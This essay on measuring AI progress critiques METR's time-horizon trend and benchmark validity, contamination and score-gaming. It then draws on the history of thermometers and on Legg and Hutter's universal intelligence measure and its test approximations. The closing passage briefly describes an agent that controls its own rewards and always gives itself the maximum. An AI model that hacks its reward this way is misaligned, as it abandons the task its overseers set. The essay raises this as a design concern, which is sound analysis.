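ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times affect METR's results. METR treats each human time as exactly known, even if it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Taking failed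 human attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

But the re-analysis could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Suppose the best models appear to go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If ordinary professionals would have needed 16 hours for the "eight-hour" tasks, there were really four doublings, one every three months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

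The level also depends on what "skilled" means. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for all tasks, a two-hour horizon in contractors' time would be 7 to 24 minutes in maintainers' time. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

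The suite can have very few tasks near the length being measured. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons were between one and four hours, and the suite had just 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training its models on those. The topics of the tasks are also public, so a developer could train for them, deliberately or not. Such training is a more serious worry than slow programmers, because it would make the rate of progress itself misleading.

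Horizons at 80% success have drawn the harshest criticism. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the extrapolations rely on converting scores from a different index into horizons. Still, one would expect a large gap in this direction if real work is messier than the tests. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although they improved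 at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

A steady doubling time means steady progress only if each doubling of human time adds about the same difficulty for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming it was a straight line. Difficulty rose in nearly a straight line over most of the range, but was almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks.

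Even when the trend is a straight line, it is unclear what "exponential" progress means. A reader commenting on *How to game the METR plot* compared three models' raw scores on the suite, which were about 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly three times o3's horizon, but someone who plotted the raw scores could describe the same year as a gain of nine percentage points. In another comment, a METR employee wrote that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the particular curve. The employee thinks it appears because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and the models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

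*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which every step is the same amount of "better", as every degree Celsius is the same amount of "hotter", and that no existing measure provides one. This seems right about capability, but human time isn't an arbitrary scale. An employer who can delegate an eight-hour job instead of a four-hour one gains four hours of work. A doubled time horizon therefore means that the model can take on jobs twice as long, but not that it is twice as capable in any other sense.

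### Measuring where the human and machine curves cross

People also fail more often on longer tasks, but METR's fixed 50% threshold doesn't account for this. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes fitting a success curve to METR's human attempts as well as the models', and defining a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than people. Human performance then sets the standard a model has to beat, as well as the unit of task length. GPT-5, for instance, was more reliable than METR's human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. Horizons defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's over the same period.

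Its weakness is that the task length at which the two curves cross depends heavily on a small difference between their slopes. Suppose the model's log-odds of success on a one-minute task are 1 higher than people's, but fall by d more than people's with each doubling of task length. The curves then cross after 1/d doublings. If d is 0.1, they cross after 10 doublings, at about 17 hours. If d is 0.05, they cross after 20, at about two years, and if it is 0.025, after 40, at about two million years. Nobody can measure the slopes precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

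Claude Opus 4.5 had a crossing horizon of 444 billion minutes, more than 800,000 years. The post's author warned against taking this literally and saw it as a sign that METR needed better human baselines. METR says that its testers did not have strong enough incentives, and the curve fitted to their results implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks. When the author assumed that well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon fell to 35.9 minutes. A measure that changes this much when one assumption changes by a factor of two is not usable yet. METR's own horizon is much more stable because it uses people only to rate the difficulty of tasks and does not require an estimate of when they would fail.

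### Tasks without a usable human time

Human working time is a good unit for tracking the rate of improvement on tasks that a skilled newcomer can finish within a day or so and a program can check. Longer tasks soon become impractical to time. Kwa and colleagues count a month of work as 167 hours, so having four people attempt each of four month-long tasks would take 2,672 hours, more than the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the whole original study. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead uses language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would take. The results fit a single curve very well, but the post has no real timings to check the estimates against.

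A task that no person has completed has no human time to put into the formula. An expert could guess that an open problem in mathematics would take 50 years, but that guess would reflect how long people have already been stuck as much as how hard the problem is for a machine. METR has a milder form of this problem whenever all its testers fail a task and it has to use an estimate instead. The horizon therefore becomes least informative when machines begin to do things that people can't.

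Some ordinary tasks are also easy for people but hard for machines, or the reverse. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the example of simple spatial puzzles, which people solved quickly and AI models often failed, while other tasks would take a person extremely long and a model very little time. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where human time correlated little with model success. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of paid work. In these areas, a model could improve a great deal without its successes shifting toward the tasks that take people longest.

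## What another measure would need to earn trust

Several measures of AI progress avoid human working time altogether, but none has won general trust. One reason is a lack of theory. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), evaluations of AI often rely on ad hoc metrics and benchmarks with no coherent theory behind them. Researchers also have no agreed way to tell a good new measure from a bad one. A good one would have to meet at least five requirements:

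1. It measures the ability it claims to measure.
2. Its scale holds across years and developers, so that a score of 60 means the same in 2024 as in 2026, whichever company built the model.
3. It survives being optimised, meaning that scores still track the ability after developers start trying to raise them.
4. It predicts something people care about, such as which systems can do a job or speed up research.
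5. Outsiders can check it without having to trust the company that reports the score.

These requirements come from psychologists' rules for validating tests, the history of the thermometer, and failed benchmarks. They also apply to comparisons with people, many of which do not meet them because their human baselines are faulty.

### The circularity problem

Psychologists often validate a new test by comparing it with an established one. If a ten-minute reading test puts children in nearly the same order as a trusted two-hour test, it probably measures reading. This kind of agreement is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires the new test to agree less closely with tests of other things. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have passed such checks. Anyone who validates a new benchmark against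 an old one may therefore be comparing it with an invalid benchmark.

The established measure of progress toward AGI is comparison with people. If a new measure ranks models in the same order as the human comparisons, it gains some credibility, but it may share their faults, and the need for it is unclear. If it ranks the models differently, either measure could be wrong. Hernández-Orallo ran into this difficulty in an early trial that gave a universal test to people and a Q-learning algorithm.

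Someone who wants to infer a quantity X, such as general ability, from an observable Y, such as test scores, needs a rule X = f(Y). To test that rule, they would already have to know X.

### How thermometers escaped a similar circle

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang calls this "the problem of nomic measurement" in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which describes how physicists dealt with it. Early thermometers were marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, with even divisions in between. In an example from NYU's lecture notes on the book, when a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which liquid expanded evenly, a physicist needed a thermometer that was already correct.

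In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to give a temperature halfway between them. On his scale, where water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, that was 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so mercury seemed best. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption, and nobody could test it without a reliable thermometer.

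In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made, a more modest question than which type was correct. Mercury thermometers did not agree. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer in crystal glass read 360.5°C and one in ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that this did not prove that air thermometers were right. But the mercury thermometers could not all be right, because one place can't have two temperatures at once.

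An AI measure can be checked the same way, by varying something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the result changes. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large collection of test results. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, which required free-text answers in an exact form, the average was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples and theirs did not. This is a rough check, since only three models appeared in both collections. Still, a scale can't reliably compare models from different developers if changing the prompt can reorder them.

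Thermometers were also first judged against people. Scientists trusted early instruments because they mostly agreed with touch, then used them to correct it. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Some early scales also took their fixed points from people. According to NYU's notes, Isaac Newton used "blood heat" in 1701 and, from about 1727, John Fowler used the hottest water that a still hand could bear. Later scales used melting ice and steam instead.

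Chang calls this process "epistemic iteration". Scientists start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that this circularity is not vicious, because the concept and the ways of measuring it improve together. Comparisons with people could serve as the starting standard, as touch did. A new measure should match them in obvious cases, such as GPT-4 being more capable than GPT-2. If it does, we could then trust it in less obvious cases where it differs from them.

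Thermometers also earned trust when different kinds agreed. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones. None was fully reliable, but all gave about −40°C. Josiah Wedgwood's clay thermometer was made for the much higher temperatures of furnaces. NYU's notes quote Chang's judgment that the standards his critics used were as poorly established as his own. The main strength of the critics' standards was that they agreed with each other.

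### Where the analogy fails

Physicists eventually found that temperature was a single quantity, but researchers dispute whether general intelligence is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joel Michell's complaint that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing that assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that statistical models of test answers test it indirectly, because the models can fail to fit. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss concepts such as poverty, which have too many aspects for a single number to capture without losing some of their meaning. If intelligence is like poverty, a search for its true scale will fail however carefully researchers build their instruments. In *The problem of coordination and the pursuit of structural constraints in psychology*, Kellen (2021) argues that evidence alone can't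 settle how a mental quantity relates to what psychologists observe.

Results from AI models appear to support a single quantity. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose scores were unreliable or barely differed between models. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as rankings within each group agreed with each other. A statistical model with one shared ability also predicted the answers about as well as a statistical model with two.

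But benchmarks can agree just because they share a format. Desai and colleagues studied benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), and found that a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Mercury thermometers made from the same glass would also have agreed with each other. Agreement is much better evidence when the measures work in different ways, as Pouillet's did.

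### What 445 benchmarks lacked

The requirement that a test should measure what it claims to is the oldest of the five, and many benchmark designers neglect it. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small OpenAI model screened these down to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one, and recorded how each worked. They found the following:

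| What the article included | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from easily available data. Reusing questions can subtly distort results. AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so AIME scores are a poor guide to how well models handle larger numbers.

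A test labeled as measuring one ability can also measure another. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't provide enough information. A biased model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by accuracy on BBQ were more similar to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

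Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure and measure nothing else, for instance by testing separately whether models can follow the required answer format. They should choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks, state the limits of any data they reuse, and check whether questions have leaked into training data. They should also compare models statistically, study the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid. Studying errors is particularly useful for a new measure because it doesn't require an established measure for comparison. If models fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, the test needs fixing.

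The review's sample excludes tests that companies publish without peer review, and two reviewers' answers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles checked twice. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The recommendation to start with a definition is also much harder to follow for general intelligence than for school arithmetic.

### When a score becomes a target

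AI developers have strong reasons to raise their models' scores, a problem that didn't arise in measuring water. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, shows how this happens. In their 2025 review, Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems. They conclude that contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in training data, has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over time. A model that has memorised an answer gets the mark without reasoning. A benchmark can also lose its value without any cheating, because when many teams use it, they keep the techniques that raise its score, and their methods gradually become specialised for it.

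Companies can also pick the version of a model that scores best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites a 2025 finding by Singh and colleagues that companies had sometimes tested several versions to overfit particular benchmarks. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, each of which would get 70% right in the long run. On a 500-question test, the standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors too high, at nearly 74%. The company can truthfully report that score even though no version is better than the others.

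Developers could also game measures that don't use questions, including prediction loss. No measure is likely to be completely immune to gaming, so it is more realistic to require that results hold up on fresh tasks of the same kind. Sometimes the scores fall but the models stay in the same order, as they mostly did on the rebuilt ImageNet test. Such a measure can still show which model is better, but not how good it is.

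### Prediction and outside checks

A measure can partly escape the circle by successfully predicting an outcome that isn't another test score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give an example from chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. People could check that prediction without settling whether the ratings measured intelligence. For a measure of general ability, the outcome might be how many of a company's projects a model completes in the following year. Researchers would need to choose the outcome in advance, since almost any measure will match some outcome by luck.

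Outsiders can rarely check current results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported results, these differed by more than 5% in about half of the groups.

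Publishing everything would make checking easier, but it would also let test questions leak into training data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that when details could help someone make a weapon, the developer should show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement. The same arrangement would work for secret test questions. People would have to trust the independent body, but that is better than having to trust the company whose model is being tested.

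### Whether AGI is too contested to measure

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal itself is a problem, partly because people use the term as if they agreed on its meaning when they don't. Vague claims are hard to refute because someone can always reinterpret the results afterwards. "Generality" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and handling data unlike that seen in training. A system could improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object to definitions that look purely technical but hide a choice about which abilities are valuable.

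Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI, and they don't claim that nobody can measure it. But they doubt that a better definition would be enough, because the word attracts hype however carefully researchers define it. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

Partial measures are compatible with most of this argument. A measure of how quickly a system learns new puzzles is useful even to people who don't consider that intelligence. Physicists also improved thermometers while disagreeing about what heat was, and many believed it was a material substance. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before calling them desirable.

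The dispute returns when someone combines partial measures into a single figure for progress toward AGI. That figure depends on how much weight each ability gets, and more accurate tests would not show which weights to use.

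## Intelligence as average success across all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a mathematical rule for choosing the weights. They condensed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence into one, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then translated each part of that definition into mathematics. The resulting score, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. It is probably the clearest definition of intelligence that doesn't involve people, though people become involved again when someone tries to use it.

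### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. In each cycle, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and no other guess does better. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" is right 64% of the time and "one" only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias and switches from "one" to "two" doubles its average winnings.

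An agent's value in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936. Researchers usually discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but then somebody has to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, for instance because the first round gives at most 1/2 and the limit halves with each later round.

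Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward this preference. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. If simple environments count more, an agent that starts from simple explanations will do better on average.

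To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since no program much shorter than the record could reproduce it. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes environment μ. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. Universal intelligence is then:

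Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all these environments μ

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would have a very low Υ, because chess is just one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards after which observations. A version of that program that remembered the previous round would score higher, and one that planned two rounds ahead would score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the maximum score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

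### A toy sum and its reversal

Suppose there are only three environments. The number of bits needed to describe each one depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Here are two agents and two possible languages:

| What the environment rewards | Agent A's value | Agent B's value | Bits in language 1 | Bits in language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the same button every time | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |
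| Alternating between two buttons | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Pressing the button that matches a colour | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |

In language 1 the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.294, and agent B scores 0.4/4 + 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.203. Language 2 might have a built-in command for matching colours, which makes the description of the third environment short. The weights are then 1/32, 1/8 and 1/4, so A scores 0.141 and B scores 0.313. By this measure, B is now more than twice as intelligent as A, although neither agent's behaviour has changed.

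A theorem limits how much K can change when the language changes. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through a translator, which is itself a program. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching languages can't add more than 100 bits to any K. That is negligible for something whose shortest program is a million bits long. But the weights depend on K exponentially, so 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

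Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the effect can be large. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", with maximum reward forever, and another leads to "hell", with no reward, and they choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise. A tester who chooses which action leads to hell can therefore give an AIXI built for a different machine almost the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter, who call the score "entirely subjective", also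 prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, a tester can choose a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Banning extravagant languages would not easily prevent this, because ordinary programs in the heaven-and-hell example need to be only about 10 bits longer than usual (2^(−10) is about 0.001). Requiring that an ordinary language be able to imitate the rigged one with a short translator would still leave someone to choose the ordinary language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Leike and Hutter mention Müller's attempt to find a natural choice based on how easily machines can simulate one another, but the distribution Müller was looking for does not exist.

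The choice of language matters much less for prediction, which is why the same mathematics works better in theories that treat compression as intelligence. A program predicting a sequence receives the next symbol whether or not its guess was right, so a bad choice of language adds only a limited number of mistakes. An agent receives only the results of the actions it takes, so if its initial assumptions make it avoid an action, it may never get evidence that they were wrong.

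These theorems describe the worst case, and no sensible tester would choose a language built around heaven and hell. But universal intelligence was supposed to avoid arbitrary choices of tasks and weights, and choosing a language means choosing weights. People are no longer the measure's target or unit, but they are still partly its source, because someone has to choose the language.

### Attempts to turn the definition into a test

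Even with an agreed language, nobody can compute Υ. To find an environment's K, a tester would have to run every shorter program to see whether any produced the same environment. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. A tester who has a 40-bit program for an environment can't rule out that a 12-bit program, still running after a billion steps, will do the same thing. The definition also requires infinitely many environments and places no limit on how long the agent spends in each.

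José Hernández-Orallo's C-test of 1998, which asks the test-taker to continue letter sequences, had already avoided the first difficulty. It replaces K with Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With base-2 logarithms, a 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 10 + 10 = 20. Long-running programs therefore count as complex, so a tester can stop searching at some point. The sequence a, d, g, j (answer: m) has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x (answer: g) has a complexity of 12 because it interleaves two patterns. The test uses only sequences with one explanation much simpler than any other, which also makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of language.

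Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, report that people's C-test results correlated highly with their results on an ordinary IQ test. This is encouraging because each question's difficulty was calculated. Demand scales, which grade how much of an ability a task requires, also try to judge difficulty from the task. But a C-test involves no actions, so it can't measure exploring or planning. It also takes a lot of computation to construct, since working out the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion others.

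Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an interactive test that would work for agents of any ability and speed. They called it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves as the test goes on. It starts with simple environments and short time limits, and moves on to harder environments and longer limits if the agent succeeds. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and agents that act at random must average zero. The agent's choices must always be able to affect its rewards, which rules out environments where it can get stuck with good rewards ("heaven") or bad ones ("hell") whatever it does.

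One of their examples is a 9 × 9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns. The agent's reward is 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1). An agent on top of Good and five squares from Evil gets 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. In one of the simplest versions, Good always moves left, so an agent can wander until a reward above 0.5 shows that it has found Good, then keep moving left. The 2010 paper specified the anytime test but included no trials of it.

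*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stayed closer to the original formula. Its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) tests agents in environments made from random programs in BF, a language whose standard version has eight symbols. If a computer picks a program's bits at random, a particular program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l). Short programs therefore come up more often, so a plain average over the sample already gives them more weight, without anyone having to calculate K. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, and reversed the sign of the rewards half the time so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

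Most agents ran in 10,000 sampled environments, with up to 100,000 rounds in each. They ranked in the expected order: a random agent was last, followed by one that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, came first. It did relatively worse in shorter trials, probably because its complex model of the world is slow to learn, while the order of the others stayed the same. Changing the number of symbols on the program's tape or swapping the order of its outputs made little difference.

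This is some evidence that a natural programming language gives sensible results, though Legg and Veness note that they tried only one. They expected other languages to favour other agents. A language like Lisp, which handles lists easily, would give more weight to environments built from lists, and one like Prolog to environments built from logical rules. They also suggest a reference machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge would be about as likely in the test as in life. That would probably make the scores more useful, but the designer would have to decide what the real world mostly consists of.

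AIQ meets some of the requirements for a trustworthy measure. Testers can generate any number of new environments, so memorised answers are of little use. The code is public, and the scale stays the same if nobody changes the language or the time limits. However, a developer could train a system on random BF programs, which might raise its AIQ without making it better at anything else. Legg and Veness judged the test by whether it ranked six simple agents in the order they expected, and did not check whether AIQ predicts success at anything outside the test.

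### Two embarrassing results

The program that averaged about 96 on twelve IQ tests was more limited than its score suggests. Sanghi and Dowe explain in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003) that it searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence", then tried standard patterns such as adding or multiplying by a fixed number. They reformatted most of the questions by hand. When they could not present a question to the program, they credited it with the average score from guessing, such as a quarter of a point for a question with four options. They had not yet programmed most common question types, including number grids, odd-one-out questions and pictures. The program still averaged 105.5 on eight tests from a book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but scored only 59 and 60 on two other tests that relied more on language and general knowledge.

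Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The questions are fixed in advance, whereas a judge in a Turing Test can follow up on anything suspicious. The result also weakened the case for the C-test, whose questions look much like those the program could answer. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that C-tests could not be universal and perhaps measured only part of intelligence. When the psychologist Douglas Detterman later challenged AI researchers to have their systems take IQ tests, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied with *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012).

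Requiring actions was meant to make a test harder to pass with a few tricks. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the 2010 test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. The people moved between coloured squares while two agents, Good and Evil, left positive and negative rewards behind them. Both agents appeared as neutral symbols, so the people had to work out which was which. Each test had seven environments, each with three to nine squares and 20 to 80 moves. On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

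People and Q-learning both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.44 respectively, so the calculated complexity did track difficulty to some extent. The test may have failed to separate them partly because its simplifications favoured Q-learning. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning in advance, and Good and Evil repeated fixed patterns without reacting to anything. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect a deeper problem, that the weights favour very simple patterns and leave almost no room for rich interaction. They suggest giving more weight to environments where agents can build on earlier knowledge and deal with other agents. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns were too random, which suits algorithms better than people.

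It's also possible that the test was right. Legg and Hutter had wondered in 2007 whether people's universal intelligence might be "not that high" compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from human senses. A person in a world of meaningless symbols can't use most of what they know. But if so, universal intelligence leaves out much of what lets people do science or run a company, and those abilities are a large part of what most people mean by progress toward AGI.

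### The weight on trivial environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments would have about 95% of the total weight. Many of these would be useless for testing because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. An agent that was brilliant at complex tasks but bad at very simple ones would score poorly. Complex environments are less useful than they seem because an agent usually sees only a small part of each. If the interesting part appears only after one particular sequence of 20 choices between two buttons, an agent pressing at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

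The problem is less severe in AIQ. After Legg and Veness removed unusable programs, only about 40% of the environments came from programs of 10 symbols or fewer, and many of the 30-symbol programs seemed incomprehensible to them. Testers could also leave out environments below some level of complexity, as Bill Hibbard proposed, or make the weights fall more slowly as complexity rises. But it is unclear where the cut-off should be, and leaving out simple environments would make it impossible to test weak agents. The anytime test avoids a fixed cut-off by adjusting complexity to each agent.

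Legg and Hutter chose the weights because they thought intelligent agents should use Occam's razor, even when it occasionally fails them. They imagine someone offering you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. By the thirteenth, saying "yes" is clearly the intelligent choice, even if the person secretly plans to shoot you for it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One can accept the principle as advice about what to believe and still doubt that it should determine how much each environment counts, since a simple environment isn't necessarily common or important.

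*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving car, however, would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. A measure of generality doesn't have to predict which system drives best, but employers and governments mostly want to know what a system can do in this world. François Chollet rejects universal scales altogether.

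### Reward as the only measure of success

Υ measures success only by reward, but Legg and Hutter argue that a tester can express almost any task this way, by rewarding a won game or a solved puzzle. They chose rewards because they could not assume that a machine would understand instructions, just as people who test animals have to use food. They acknowledge that the test therefore mixes up solving a task with working out what the task is. This drawback matters more now than it did in 2007, because a modern language model can read instructions, and a test that withholds them partly measures how quickly the model can guess what the tester wants.

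People's brains generate their own rewards, such as the pain of touching something hot, rather than receiving them from the universe. If an agent controlled its own rewards, its best strategy would be to always give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They would prefer a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but they treat it as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple.

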